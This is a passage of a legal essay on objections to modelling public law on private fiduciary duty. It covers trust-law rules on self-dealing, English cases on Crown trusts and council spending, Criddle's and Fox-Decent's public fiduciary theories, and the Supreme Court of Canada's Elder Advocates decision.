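# Objections to Modeling Public Law on Private Fiduciary Duty

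## What private fiduciary duty is, and what it means to extend it to government

Public fiduciary theory is the view that governments and officials hold public power under fiduciary duties, and that private law helps to explain what those duties require. A fiduciary holds discretionary power over another's affairs and must use it for that person, called the beneficiary, or for a set purpose. *Fiduciary Government* (Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, 2018) traces the comparison between rulers and trustees through Cicero, who likened governing to the office of a trustee, and John Locke, who called legislative power "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". James Madison described the American state and federal governments as "agents and trustees of the people". Scholars largely neglected the idea in the twentieth century until the 1990s, when several began to draw detailed parallels between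 private fiduciary law and the limits on public power.

Most objections to the theory claim that private law has some feature that government lacks. To judge them, a reader needs a fairly exact understanding of private fiduciary duty.

### The standard fiduciaries

The trustee is the model fiduciary. A settlor transfers property to the trustee, who becomes its legal owner and must manage it for the beneficiaries. The trustee uses his own judgment within the terms of the trust deed, and a beneficiary who prefers different investments cannot simply order him to make them. The beneficiaries can, however, end the trust and take the property if they are all adults of sound mind and together hold the whole benefit of it. In English law, this is the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841).

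An agent acts for another person, called her principal. On the agency model, as Criddle and colleagues describe it, the principal's present instructions or preferences should decide how the agent uses her discretion, while a trustee has more room to follow his own view of what is best. A company director owes his duties to the company, a legal person distinct from its shareholders, and has to take commercial risks that would be reckless for a trustee. American courts allow for this through the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess informed, disinterested decisions that directors make in good faith. A guardian is responsible for a child, or for an adult who lacks mental capacity, so her ward may be unable to instruct her or validly consent to what she does.

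Courts built up this list by comparison. The private law scholar Peter Birks wrote that a fiduciary relationship is one analogous to that between a trustee and a beneficiary. Anyone who compares a government with a private fiduciary is therefore drawing "an analogy with an analogy", as the legal philosopher Endicott remarks in *The Public Trust* (2018).

### The duties, the strict rules and the remedies

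All four owe a duty of loyalty, so they must use the entrusted power for the beneficiary and not for themselves or a third party. The classic English statement is Lord Justice Millett's, in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew*, that a principal "is entitled to the single-minded loyalty of his fiduciary" (quoted in Wilde (2025), *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*). Birks ranked private-law duties by how much they demand. Some only forbid people to harm one another, others require one person to improve another's position, and a fiduciary must do so without regard to his own advantage.

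Fiduciaries owe a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty, but lawyers disagree about whether the duty of care is itself fiduciary. Millett thought it was not, because a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" is careless but not disloyal, and so breaches no fiduciary duty. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, by Criddle and Fox-Decent, treats care as a fiduciary duty that governs how decisions are made. On this account, the fiduciary must clarify the problem, identify the actions open to her, weigh them, and reach an objectively reasonable justification for the one she takes. The disagreement matters for government because a great many complaints about officials allege bad judgment but not self-enrichment.

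A fiduciary with several beneficiaries also owes them a duty of impartiality. Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life and leaves the capital to her children. The widow benefits most from investments that pay a high income but lose their value, while her children benefit most from shares that grow without paying dividends. The trustee may not pick a favourite, but he need not treat everyone equally, since the deed may give one person more than another.

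Two strict rules back up the duty of loyalty. The no-conflict rule bars a fiduciary from acting where his own interest conflicts or might conflict with his duty, unless he is authorized to do so. In *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie Brothers*, a railway company had ordered iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, from a firm in which the company's chairman was a partner. The House of Lords refused to let the firm enforce the contract. The chairman had a duty to get the company the lowest price, but as a partner in the firm he stood to gain from a high one. The company did not have to prove that his interest had prevailed over his duty.

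The no-profit rule bars a fiduciary from keeping unauthorized gains from his position. Lawyers often trace it to *Keech v Sandford* (1726), where a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took it for himself. Lord Chancellor King did not accuse him of fraud, and admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be the one person who could not have the lease, but ordered him to hand it over with the profits. It is still unsettled whether this rule is only a branch of the no-conflict rule, and Wilde finds the practitioners' textbooks divided on the question.

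Most of the remedies come from equity, the body of law, first developed by the English Court of Chancery, that created trusts. A court can set a transaction aside (rescission), so that each side gives back what it received. It can order an account of profits, which requires the fiduciary to hand over his gain whether or not the beneficiary lost anything. Often it will also declare a constructive trust, which treats the gain as the beneficiary's own property. It can award compensation for loss, and it can replace a trustee to protect the fund from further breaches. In *Liberty in Loyalty*, Criddle (2017) treats rescission, constructive trust and the surrender of profits as the customary remedies for disloyalty.

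### A trustee buys the trust's land

A trustee holds a field for two beneficiaries, Ana and Ben. A valuer puts it at 100,000. Without asking anyone's permission, the trustee buys the field himself at that price, pays the money into the trust, and a year later resells the field to a stranger for 130,000.

Ana and Ben can each sue without the other. Edelman (2013), in *Understanding the "Self Dealing" Rule in Equity*, takes the orthodox rule from the English case *Tito v Waddell (No 2)*: when a trustee sells trust property to himself, any beneficiary can have the sale set aside, "however fair the transaction". American statutes contain much the same rule. The West Virginia Legislature's *Duty of loyalty* section gives the right to a beneficiary whom the transaction affects. A neighbour who merely thinks the trustee behaved badly has no standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to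 court.

If the trustee still owned the field, the obvious order would be to return it to the trust and the 100,000 to him. But he has resold it, and a stranger who bought in good faith, with no notice of the breach, keeps the field. The trustee must instead account for 30,000. That sum goes into the trust fund, where Ana and Ben take it on the terms of the deed, and Ana gets no larger share for having sued. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Duty of loyalty* section, a trustee must disgorge any profit "to the trust" once a beneficiary has avoided the sale.

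The trust received 100,000 for a field worth 100,000, so the 30,000 profit does not measure a loss. If the valuer was wrong and the field was really worth 120,000 on the day of the sale, the trust lost 20,000, which the beneficiaries could claim as compensation. They may have to choose between that compensation and the profit, and they would do better to take the profit.

Courts can soften the result with an allowance for the fiduciary's work and skill. The largest recent example is *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2025, in which senior people in a business had diverted an asset-recovery contract to themselves. The trial judge let them keep 25 per cent of their net profits and ordered them to pay the remaining $134 million. At that rate the trustee would keep 7,500 and pay 22,500, but since he only bought and resold a field, he would struggle to show any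 skill that justified an allowance.

The rule applies even if the trustee is honest. In *In re Fulton* (1938), a New York court relied on a statement of the rule under which it is "immaterial" whether the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price. The same statement covers a sale to the trustee's spouse. Lord Eldon had explained the reason in *Ex parte Lacey* (1802). A trustee might learn, through managing the land, that there is a valuable coal mine under it. If he buys the land without mentioning the mine and later denies that he knew, a court can rarely prove otherwise. Eldon thought the truth could not be established in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, so the rule covers honest purchases as well as dishonest ones.

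Edelman, a judge in Western Australia when he wrote, doubts this. Judges decide almost daily what people knew, as the Court of Appeal pointed out in *Holder v Holder*. He thinks the simpler explanation is that nobody can contract with himself, so the trustee's purchase was void from the start. The UK Supreme Court instead bases the no-profit rule on deterrence. A fiduciary who knows he will have to give up the gain has little reason to give in to temptation, so the court refused to let the *Rukhadze* defendants argue that they would have made the same money without any breach. This rationale survives Edelman's criticism because it does not assume that courts are bad at finding facts.

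The trustee could have bought the field lawfully if the deed or a statute had permitted it, the beneficiaries had agreed after full disclosure, or a court had approved the sale. Courts take a beneficiary's refusal seriously. *Purchase of Trust Property by a Trustee*, a 1961 article in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, recounts a New Zealand case in which a trustee offered to buy the family sheep station. Well-informed witnesses called his price adequate, but the court refused because two of the beneficiaries objected and there was no need to sell at that time.

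### Instance, analogy or metaphor

Suppose now that the state owns the field and the buyer is the minister in charge of public land. She too pays 100,000 and resells for 130,000. The consequences of calling her a trustee depend on how literally the speaker means it, and Endicott distinguishes three possibilities.

Extending fiduciary duty to government may mean that public duties are themselves fiduciary duties. The minister is then a fiduciary just as a company director is, and the private rules apply to her unless there is a reason to exempt her. She owes the 30,000, her good faith does not excuse her, and somebody must have standing to claim the money. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, the best-known modern defenders of the theory, hold a version of this view. They argue that the state's authority has the properties that make any relationship fiduciary.

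A weaker claim is that public duties are analogous to private ones, so a private rule applies to government only as far as the resemblance supports it. The American law professor Ethan Leib bases such an analogy on shared features: both relationships depend on trust, involve power, create dependence and are open to abuse. On this approach, whether the strict rule should bind the minister depends on whether the reasons for it apply to her. Eldon's reason does, since she may know about the coal. The exception for consent is harder to apply, because no group of citizens can waive the objection on behalf of the rest. Approval by an independent body might have to replace consent.

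The word "trustee" may instead be a metaphor. Endicott observes that a metaphor is striking because the two things it compares are so different, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from it. Saying that the minister betrayed a trust condemns what she did, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can recover the 30,000 or whether a court should hear the claim. Paul Finn, the Australian jurist whose work in the 1990s did much to revive the theory, denied that the trusteeship of government is only a metaphor. Endicott reads the modern theory as claiming that public duties are instances of fiduciary duty and are therefore analogous to the private ones. He rejects both claims as a general account of public duties.

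### The four objections

Critics have raised four main objections to the theory.

- The duty is indeterminate: it is unclear who the beneficiaries of government are, and what loyalty to millions of people with opposed interests would require.
- The duty lacks a remedy: the claimants and court orders that make private duties enforceable have no workable counterpart against a government.
- Enforcement would put judges in place of voters, by giving courts the last word on political choices.
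- The theory misreads private law, either in what fiduciary duties require or in where they came from.

The minister's purchase is an easy case for the theory because she enriched herself. It is harder to apply the theory to a government that closes a hospital in one town to build a larger one in another. No official has profited, so the no-profit rule is not at issue. The remaining duties are loyalty, care and impartiality, owed to two towns that want opposite things.

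A person who calls that government a trustee only as a metaphor isn't promising a lawsuit or relying on precedent, so the four objections barely affect his position. Someone who argues by analogy has more to defend, because she must show that choosing between the towns is close enough to what a trustee does for the widow and the children. If that comparison fails, she can drop it and keep others, such as the bar on self-dealing.

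The claim that government simply is a fiduciary is the hardest to defend. Its defenders can fairly reply that directors, agents and guardians already differ a good deal, so one more kind of fiduciary need not be alarming. But if the duty is to bind in court as private duties do, they still have to identify a beneficiary, a standard judges can apply, who can sue and what a court can order. They also have to describe private law correctly, because they say its categories already cover government. They can avoid these demands by weakening the claim, but then they assert less. Endicott thinks the greatest risk to the project is that nobody will be able to disagree with it, since "everything, after all, is somewhat like everything else".

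## 1882 to 1981: How courts handled claims that government was a trustee

People asked courts to treat governments as trustees long before scholars built a theory on the idea. English judges said that the Crown's "trust" was not one a court could enforce. But they did enforce a duty on local councils spending their ratepayers' money, and used it to stop high wages, free bus travel and cheap fares.

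### Trusts in the higher sense

In 1882 the House of Lords decided *Kinloch v Secretary of State for India*, a case about booty from Kirwee in India that Queen Victoria had assigned to the Secretary of State "in trust" for the soldiers who took part in the campaign. A parliamentary question recorded in Hansard gives an idea of the grievance: the government of India had received the money in 1858, took ten years to distribute it and was said to have refused to account for it. Kinloch asked the court to administer the fund, as a beneficiary of a private trust can.

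He lost because the House of Lords held that the Secretary of State was not that kind of trustee. Lord Selborne, whom Endicott quotes, said that the words "in trust for" could properly describe two different things. A trust "in the lower sense" is the ordinary kind, which courts of equity administer. A trust "in the higher sense", which lawyers also call a political trust, is a duty that a public officer carries out under the Crown's direction, as part of the Crown's own authority, and courts of equity do not administer it. Lord O'Hagan said more bluntly that "there is no magic in the word 'trust'". The soldiers had to turn to the government itself, and the Treasury decided what should happen to the disputed remainder of the booty.

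Endicott takes "higher" to refer to moral importance, so on his reading the "higher" trust can be the one nobody can enforce. He thinks no trust ranks above the general duty of public authorities to serve the public, but that most of that duty is not a matter for judges.

The distinction did far more damage to the claimants in *Tito v Waddell (No 2)*, a case about Ocean Island in the Pacific. About 500 people, the Banabans, lived on the island when prospectors found phosphate there in 1900. A British company mined it for twenty years, and then the governments of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand took over the business through the British Phosphate Commissioners. By the time of the trial, the miners had stripped about three-quarters of the island, and most of the Banabans had long since moved to Rabi, an island that was bought for them in 1942 from a phosphate royalty fund. The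 case took 206 days in court, and the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, spent another 13 days visiting Ocean Island.

The Banabans complained of two transactions, according to the law report in The Times (1976). In 1931 the colonial authorities took 150 acres by compulsion, and a Crown officer set the royalty the commissioners would pay for the phosphate. The Banabans said this put the Crown on both sides of the bargain and that the royalty was too low. In 1947 they agreed to a further sale of mining rights. They argued that the Crown, as their fiduciary, should have told them it was selling the phosphate to Australian and New Zealand buyers for less than its true value, or at least made sure they had independent advice.

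Megarry dismissed both claims. The legislation behind the 1931 transaction said that royalties were to be held "in trust", but he followed *Kinloch* and held that those words do not necessarily create a trust that a court can enforce. A judge has to read the whole document in context, and here the wording suggested a governmental obligation, which fell on the colony's government, not the United Kingdom's. He added that a statute that gives an official a function to perform does not generally make him a fiduciary. The 1947 agreement gave the Banabans' case even less support.

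By private-law standards, the Banabans had a strong case. The trustee who bought Ana and Ben's field had at least paid the valuer's price, and he still had to hand over his profit under a rule that Edelman takes from this same judgment. The court never applied that rule to the Banabans' claim because Megarry classified the Crown's duty as governmental, which made it irrelevant who had set the royalty or whether it was fair.

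They had more success with an ordinary contract claim. The mining company had promised to replant land with coconuts and other trees when it had finished using it, though the promise covered at most a sixth of the island. Megarry held that the commissioners had taken on that promise along with the business. He awarded damages but declined to order the replanting.

*Kinloch* and *Tito* show that the word "trust" in an official text is not enough to make the Crown a trustee, even when the text names the people who are supposed to benefit. They do not establish that the Crown can never be a trustee. Both decisions depended on what a particular document meant, so a clearer document might have produced a different result.

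### Three councils and their ratepayers

English councils were in a different position. A council has only the powers that statute gives it, and a court can strike down anything the council does beyond them as *ultra vires*. Councils also raised much of their money from rates, a local tax on property, so they were spending the money of an identifiable group of people.

The first of the three main cases came from Poplar, in the East End of London. Its Labour council paid its lowest-grade adult workers at least £4 a week, and kept to that figure while the cost of living fell in a single year from 176 to 82 per cent above its pre-war level. The council explained that a public authority ought to be "a model employer". One statute allowed it to pay such wages as it "may think fit", but another required an auditor to disallow any unlawful spending and charge it personally to whoever had authorized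 it, a penalty known as a surcharge. The auditor surcharged councillors £5,000. They included George Lansbury, who later led the Labour Party.

The Court of Appeal sided with the councillors by a majority. Lord Justice Scrutton said that he would probably not have approved the wages himself, but that setting them was Poplar's job unless they exceeded the reasonable limits of a representative body's discretion. The House of Lords restored the surcharge in *Roberts v Hopwood* (1925). Nobody accused the councillors of bad faith, but the Law Lords thought they had erred by basing the wages on their idea of a model employer without regard to the cost of living or the kind of work, so that part of the money was really a gift.

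Fiduciary theorists remember the case for Lord Atkinson's comparison of the council to "trustees or managers" of other people's property. The main ground for the decision, however, was that the council had gone outside its statutory discretion by relying on the wrong considerations. The comparison supported this ground by explaining why the council should have taken the ratepayers' interests into account.

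The duty mattered more in *Prescott v Birmingham Corporation*. Birmingham let old-age pensioners travel free on its buses between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., except on Saturdays. About 70,000 people qualified and 40,000 used the scheme. The trade magazine Commercial Motor put the cost at about £90,000 a year, or a little over £2 per user. A ratepayer named Prescott sued, and Mr Justice Vaisey held that the scheme was *ultra vires*. Commercial Motor's *Free Travel Appeal Dismissed* (1954) reported that the Court of Appeal agreed. The decision appeared in the law reports the following year.

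Lord Justice Jenkins, who gave the judgment, said that councils owed their ratepayers a fiduciary duty analogous to a trustee's when spending the money ratepayers had contributed, but he did not say that councils were trustees. He said that Birmingham was making a present to one class of people at the expense of the rest. In the terms of the previous section, this is an argument by analogy. The Court applied a trustee's duty to take care with other people's money, but not the rest of trust law.

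More than twenty councils besides Birmingham had been waiting for the first ruling, according to Commercial Motor's *Over 20 Councils Await Court Ruling on Free Travel*. Prescott claimed that £180,000 had to be returned to the rate fund. Birmingham promoted a bill in Parliament to make free travel lawful, and the Transport Act 1968 later gave councils outside London a general power to pay for such concessions.

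*Bromley v Greater London Council*, decided in December 1981, was the largest of the three. Labour had won control of the Greater London Council (GLC) after promising cheaper public transport, and that October it cut bus and Underground fares by at least a quarter. To pay for this it levied an extra rate of 6.1p in the pound. Albert Booth, Labour's transport spokesman, set out the figures in a Commons debate in Hansard (1981):

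| Part of the transport bill | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fare cuts | 64.5 |
| Deficit left by the previous Conservative council | 48 |
| Better services | 4.7 |
| Central government grant lost because the GLC spent too much | 111 |
| Total | about 228 |

London's ratepayers had to pay nearly twice what the transport policy itself cost, because the government cut its grant to councils that spent more than it thought proper. This extra cost mattered a good deal in court.

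Bromley, a Conservative borough in outer London, challenged the rate. It lost in the High Court but won unanimously on appeal, first in the Court of Appeal within days and then in the House of Lords. The Law Lords relied partly on the Transport (London) Act 1969, which in their view required the GLC to run transport on something like business principles. They also held that the council had breached its duty to the ratepayers, as Commercial Motor reported in *Lord's GLC ruling* (1981). Because these grounds supported each other, it is hard to say whether the duty alone would have defeated the policy. The duty probably mattered more here than in Poplar's case, since the lost grant made the burden on ratepayers so large relative to the benefit to passengers.

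The GLC could not rely on its election promise as a defence. *Councillors' Duties replace Election Promises*, a summary of the case, explains that a majority may not treat itself as bound to keep its promises "whatever the cost". Councillors have to consider the matter afresh once in office.

### Were the judges choosing between political programs?

Critics had been objecting to auditors' powers over council spending since the 1920s. In a debate in Hansard (1927), a speaker warned that auditors could now surcharge councillors for any spending they regarded as unreasonable, without "the slightest" proof of corruption or negligence. The other side answered, in Hansard's *Audit (Local Authorities) Bill*, that the charge of party prejudice was unfounded and that an auditor applied the same test to an extravagant lunch as to extravagant wages.

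That answer is not very convincing. Most people can agree on when a council has spent too much on lunch, but whether it should pay its road sweepers more than the market rate is a question people vote on. In all three cases, the judges stopped a council from being more generous than they thought it should be.

Booth made the democratic case against *Bromley* within days of the decision. The GLC had put its fares policy to the voters and won. The minister who introduced the 1969 Act had told Parliament that the council might want to hold fares down while costs rose, and that "It is free to do so. But it has to bear the cost." Booth thought the Law Lords had overridden both the voters and Parliament. He also denied that the policy was extreme, since the subsidy came to 46 per cent of London Transport's running costs, against 56 per cent in Paris and about 70 per cent in Brussels.

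Booth was answering the Transport Secretary, David Howell, who had defended the ruling four days earlier. Howell had said that taking subsidies to "ridiculous extremes" upset "the fair balance between the ratepayer and the fare payer" (Hansard, 1981). When Booth spoke, a Conservative MP, Michael Shersby, defended small businesses and households just too well off to get a rebate on their rates, and noted that commuters from outside London got the cheap fares without paying London rates.

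This partly answers the democratic objection. A company paid rates on its premises but had no vote in council elections. If a majority can spend money raised largely from people who cannot vote it out, a legal duty to consider those people makes sense. The argument is weaker for the many ratepayers who did have votes, because losing an election did not make them as dependent on the council as a beneficiary is on a trustee.

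In the ratepayer cases, the courts also had to choose a beneficiary, and the judges compared ratepayers to the beneficiaries of a trust. But a council raises rates to spend them on others, including children, pensioners and bus passengers, and a trustee with a duty of impartiality can't consider only the beneficiary who complains about the cost. Lord Denning, in the Court of Appeal, did speak of a balance between travellers and ratepayers. Once a court accepts that both groups count, the trust comparison is little help in deciding how much each should get.

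### What the duty became

The GLC's second plan cut fares by an average of a quarter, and this time the courts upheld it, because it rested on a "carefully researched strategy for transport in London as a whole", quoted in Commercial Motor's *Ratepayers pay for election gimmick*. The magazine plainly disliked the GLC, which makes its account of the council's victory more credible. Since the two cuts were roughly similar in size, the duty looks more like a requirement to weigh the cost of generous subsidies properly first than a ban on them. Councils still found it hard to know what the law allowed. When Booth asked for legislation to clarify the position of councils outside London, Howell refused, saying in Hansard (1982) that he was not convinced it was necessary.

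Later judges have kept the duty but used it sparingly. In a 2012 case, a council argued that its leases with a company, Charles Terence Estates, were void because it had breached its fiduciary duty by agreeing to them. The Court of Appeal held the council to the leases. Lord Justice Maurice Kay, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Council cannot escape leases on grounds of own breaches of fiduciary duty*, stressed that there had been no private profit, no conflict of interest and no "off-piste political judgment". He found nothing as bad as in the three earlier cases, which concerned Poplar's wages, Birmingham's gift and the doubled burden in London. A breach can still make a council's decision void when an interested party challenges it in public-law proceedings, according to Estates Gazette's summary of the law from those three cases.

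The strict fiduciary rules concern private profit and conflicts of interest, and none of the three cases, from Poplar, Birmingham and London, involved either. The courts enforced something closer to a duty of care in spending, which Lord Justice Millett would not have called fiduciary.

American law comes closer to a working system. State courts have long allowed local taxpayers to sue to stop a city or county from spending money illegally, and the US Supreme Court approved of such suits in *Crampton v Zabriskie* (1879). In *Frothingham v Mellon* (1923) it explained them by a fiduciary comparison, likening a taxpayer's relationship with his city to a shareholder's with a company. But in the same decision the Court refused to let a federal taxpayer bring a similar suit, because her share of the national treasury was tiny and she held it in common with millions of others. Local taxpayers' suits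 also concern unlawful spending, while a lawful but foolish policy is normally left to voters at the next election.

English judges enforced a duty of this kind for most of a century, so courts are able to do it. The claimants were identifiable, the orders worked and, in Poplar, the councillors were surcharged. The judges managed this because they applied the duty only to local bodies with limited powers, and only for the one group whose money was at stake. It is much more doubtful whether they should have done it at all, and a theory that extends the duty to national governments and everyone they govern cannot rely on either limit.

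## 1995 to 2011: The modern theory, and the Supreme Court of Canada's limits on it

Paul Finn's 1995 essay *The Forgotten "Trust"* started from the premise that the most fundamental fiduciary relationship in society is the one between the state, with its officers and agencies, and the people. That relationship is far broader than the one between a council and its ratepayers. Finn meant the premise literally, as a claim about law as well as political morality.

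The idea is older in English law than *Kinloch* suggests. Finn, in a passage reproduced by the Accountability Round Table, an Australian group, traces it to the seventeenth century, when common lawyers came to think that officers of government held trusts for the public and had to answer for how they used their offices. Judges used this language freely, though they could not add that the power came from the people, because that would have been treason under a monarchy. In a 1771 case that Endicott cites, Lord Mansfield said that paying £200 for a post as a ship's purser would be "a corruption of a public trust". The Australian Chief Justice Robert French, whom Solomon quotes in *Public office as is a public trust*, thought such language faded once statutes, parliamentary scrutiny and ministerial accountability took over its role, and returned in the late twentieth century when people lost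 faith in them.

Finn (2010), in *Public Trusts, Public Fiduciaries*, distinguished two legal uses of his premise. One is to justify enforceable standards of conduct for officials, which would cover the minister's land purchase. The other is to limit how government uses its powers, for the benefit of the public or some part of it, which would cover the choice between two towns' hospitals. Finn called this second use, on which the modern theory depends, "much more problematic", and mentioned that Leslie Zines, a fellow Australian lawyer, considered it a "heresy".

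### Entrustment, control and duty

American agencies make a great deal of law. Congress let the Federal Trade Commission, for instance, act against "unfair methods of competition" and left it to work out what those are. Scholars had offered several reasons for letting unelected officials do this: agencies merely carried out Congress's instructions, they were neutral experts, they gave every interest group a hearing, or the president controlled them. Criddle (2006), in *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law*, objected that none of these accounts for the discretion agencies have. Private law has for centuries governed people who hold discretion over the affairs of others, and he thought administrative law had come to use the same three elements as those private relationships: entrustment, residual control and fiduciary duty.

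Entrustment means that one person stands in for another, with some discretion over the other's welfare. The other person has usually agreed to this, but the law also treats a guardian as entrusted with a child who never appointed her. In the public version, Congress and the president act as "proxy settlors" for the people. Congress creates the agency and fixes its purposes, much as a settlor writes a trust deed, and the president appoints its senior officers with the Senate's consent. Criddle thinks the Constitution divides these roles so that neither can capture an agency for itself. The beneficiaries are the people Congress meant the statute to serve. They are often the whole public, but may be a smaller group, such as welfare recipients, or even people abroad who receive American aid.

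Residual control is whatever power the entrusting party keeps. A principal can usually dismiss an agent at will, while the beneficiaries of a trust generally have to show a court good cause to remove the trustee. Congress can rewrite an agency's statute, but since 1983 the Supreme Court has not let it veto individual regulations. As the law stood in 2006, the president could dismiss some agency heads over policy but not others. These gaps in control will alarm anyone who thinks agencies are legitimate only if elected politicians control them. Criddle thinks the gaps do some good, because a board that interferes in every decision its managers make loses the benefit of having hired them.

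Fiduciary duty constrains the agency where nobody controls it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, and issue the final version with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they have come to require that the agency answer the main criticisms, weigh reasonable alternatives and explain any departure from its past decisions. Criddle thinks this procedure makes better sense as a duty of care than as a kind of democracy, which is how people usually defend it. He points out that the commenters have no vote, and that the agency can reject every objection as long as its reasons are minimally rational. He finds the duty of loyalty in the rules against self-interested transactions and against arbitrary discrimination between beneficiaries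 in the same position. He admits that courts seldom call any of these duties fiduciary.

An American agency that closed the hospital would therefore have to show a court why it preferred the larger one and how it dealt with the first town's objections. The court would not ask whether it would have made the same choice itself.

Criddle's most detailed example is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power. The doctrine comes from a private-law maxim that someone who holds delegated power cannot delegate it further, and Locke applied the same reasoning to legislatures. Applied strictly, it would forbid much of modern government, since Congress has no time to set every emissions standard or assess every new drug. The U.S. Supreme Court requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has accepted principles as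 vague as awarding broadcast licences in "the public interest". When Criddle wrote, the Court had not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935.

The Court seems to have abandoned the rule without admitting it. Criddle replies that private law moved in the same direction. Justice Story recognized in the nineteenth century that the terms of an appointment, or the custom of a trade, could allow an agent to delegate. Trustees now routinely hire professional investment managers, and may sometimes have a duty to, but they still may not transfer the whole responsibility for the trust to someone else. On his account, the weak constitutional rule matches what the old maxim has become in private law.

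The resemblance is real, but it doesn't prove that agencies are fiduciaries. Investment and pollution control both became too complicated for generalists, and any sensible legal system would have relaxed a ban on delegation in response. The fiduciary theory also explains less than it seems to, because it fits both *Chevron* and the decision overruling it. Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Criddle argued that the doctrine rested "firmly on a fiduciary theory", because Congress had entrusted the agency with filling the gap, though he conceded that this delegation was usually a fiction. The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. A fiduciary theorist could defend that decision about as easily, since courts, not trustees, have the last word on what a trust deed means.

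Criddle said the fiduciary model would not settle the argument about whether agencies are legitimate, and he repeated a judge's warning that metaphors which begin by liberating thought can end by enslaving it. He still used the model to recommend that courts widen standing for beneficiaries who cannot protect themselves through the democratic process, and that they review agencies more strictly where the president has little control over them. Leib and Galoob, whose 2016 exchange with the theorists is covered in a later section, called the viability of a fiduciary theory of administration an open question.

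### Representing people who have no opinion

The democratic objection is that voters choose the president but not the heads of agencies. Some American scholars concluded that the president should direct all federal rulemaking, as a proxy for the will of the people. Criddle (2010), in *Fiduciary Administration*, answered that on most regulatory questions there is no such will, because voters pay little attention to rulemaking and so never form coherent preferences about it. Even if they did, he argued, the president would not be a reliable guide to what the majority wanted.

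Criddle's alternative is "fiduciary representation", in which an agency represents the public by deliberating properly and acting reasonably for the public's welfare, under duties that include fairness, integrity and transparency. He concludes that Congress may sometimes represent the people better by giving the final decision to an unelected administrator than to the elected president.

Criddle's argument is persuasive for the permitted level of a chemical in drinking water, on which hardly anyone has ever cast a vote. It is much less persuasive for a decision like the Greater London Council's fare cut, which was an election promise. An official who reasoned carefully and decided against the cut would have been overruling the voters. The argument works best where the public has no settled view, but the public does have one on many of the decisions people care most about.

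### Power without consent

A framework that starts with entrustment is awkward to apply to a whole state, because most people never agreed to their state's authority and can't end it by objecting. Social contract theories have to assume that they consented. Evan Fox-Decent's *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) tries to do without that assumption.

His argument, which draws on Hobbes and Kant, runs roughly as follows. People are equals, so nobody has a right to rule another merely because he is stronger. But they cannot live together securely unless someone makes laws, judges disputes and enforces the results, and no private person is entitled to do those things on his own authority. The state therefore has powers that its subjects can neither refuse nor exercise for themselves. Holding these powers is consistent with the subjects' equality only if the state holds them on the subjects' behalf,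 because a state that used them for its own ends would be dominating people.

Kant's account of parents supplies a private model. Parents bring a child into the world without her consent and then decide nearly everything for her. Their power is rightful because they hold it for her sake. The duty comes with the power and does not depend on a promise.

A state cannot serve each of its millions of subjects as an agent serves his principal, so Fox-Decent changes what loyalty means. The basic fiduciary duty, in a line that Endicott quotes, is "fidelity to the other-regarding purposes for which fiduciary power is held". The trustees of a charity for the poor owe something similar. They have to spend the money on relieving poverty, but no particular poor person can demand a share. A health ministry, likewise, could close a hospital to improve treatment but not to punish a town for the way it voted.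 (Critics soon asked how much further than this the duty goes, and the theorists' replies come in the next section.)

The change makes the theory fit government better but private law worse. In Lord Justice Millett's account, a fiduciary owes single-minded loyalty to a principal, who can sue him. A purpose can't sue anyone, so in English law the Attorney General enforces charitable trusts. Fox-Decent's reasoning also leads first to a condition that power must meet to be legitimate. Someone could accept that condition and still think that elections and parliaments, rather than judges, should enforce it.

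Canadian law gave Fox-Decent a reason to think courts could play a part. Courts there had already held that the Crown owes fiduciary duties to Indigenous peoples, who had never hired it as their agent. He thought this showed that a state can be a fiduciary for people under its power, and he saw no reason in principle to limit the duty to one group.

### The nursing-home charges

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011) is the leading judgment on how far such duties extend. Alberta had to pay for the medical care of people in nursing homes and long-term hospitals, but the homes could charge residents for housing and meals, up to a provincial maximum. About 12,500 residents, more than half of them 85 or older, sued as a class. They alleged that Alberta had raised the maximum in 2003 knowing that homes used the money to subsidize care, and had told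 the homes to charge the full amount. James Darwish, who led the claim, became suspicious while preparing tax returns for his late mother's estate. The local health authority told him that about two-thirds of her monthly charge had been for a "care component".

The residents claimed that Alberta owed them a fiduciary duty to keep the charge fair, make it reflect the real cost of room and board, and set it in their best interests. Alberta asked the courts to strike this claim out before trial, so the judges assumed the alleged facts were true and considered only whether the claim was bound to fail. The first judge struck it out, but Alberta's Court of Appeal restored it.

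Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for all nine judges of the Supreme Court, did not say that governments are exempt. Lord Selborne had put the Crown's trusts in a category of their own, but McLachlin held that "the same broad principles" apply to governments as to private people. Some relationships, such as trustee and beneficiary or solicitor and client, are fiduciary automatically. Outside these settled categories, a claimant has to show that she is vulnerable because of the relationship itself, and also:

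- that the alleged fiduciary undertook to act in her best interests;
- that she belongs to a defined class of people who are vulnerable to the fiduciary's control;
- that the fiduciary's use of its power could harm a legal or substantial practical interest of hers.

Governments will seldom meet any of these conditions. The undertaking is the hardest to prove, because the claimant must show that the fiduciary set aside everyone else's interests in favour of hers, at least for the interest at stake. A government has to divide limited money between groups with equally good claims, so it rarely promises this. Having the power to affect someone's interests does not amount to such a promise. If the claimant relies on a statute, its words must clearly support the undertaking. If she says the undertaking was implied, her relationship with the government must generally closely resemble one of the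 settled categories.

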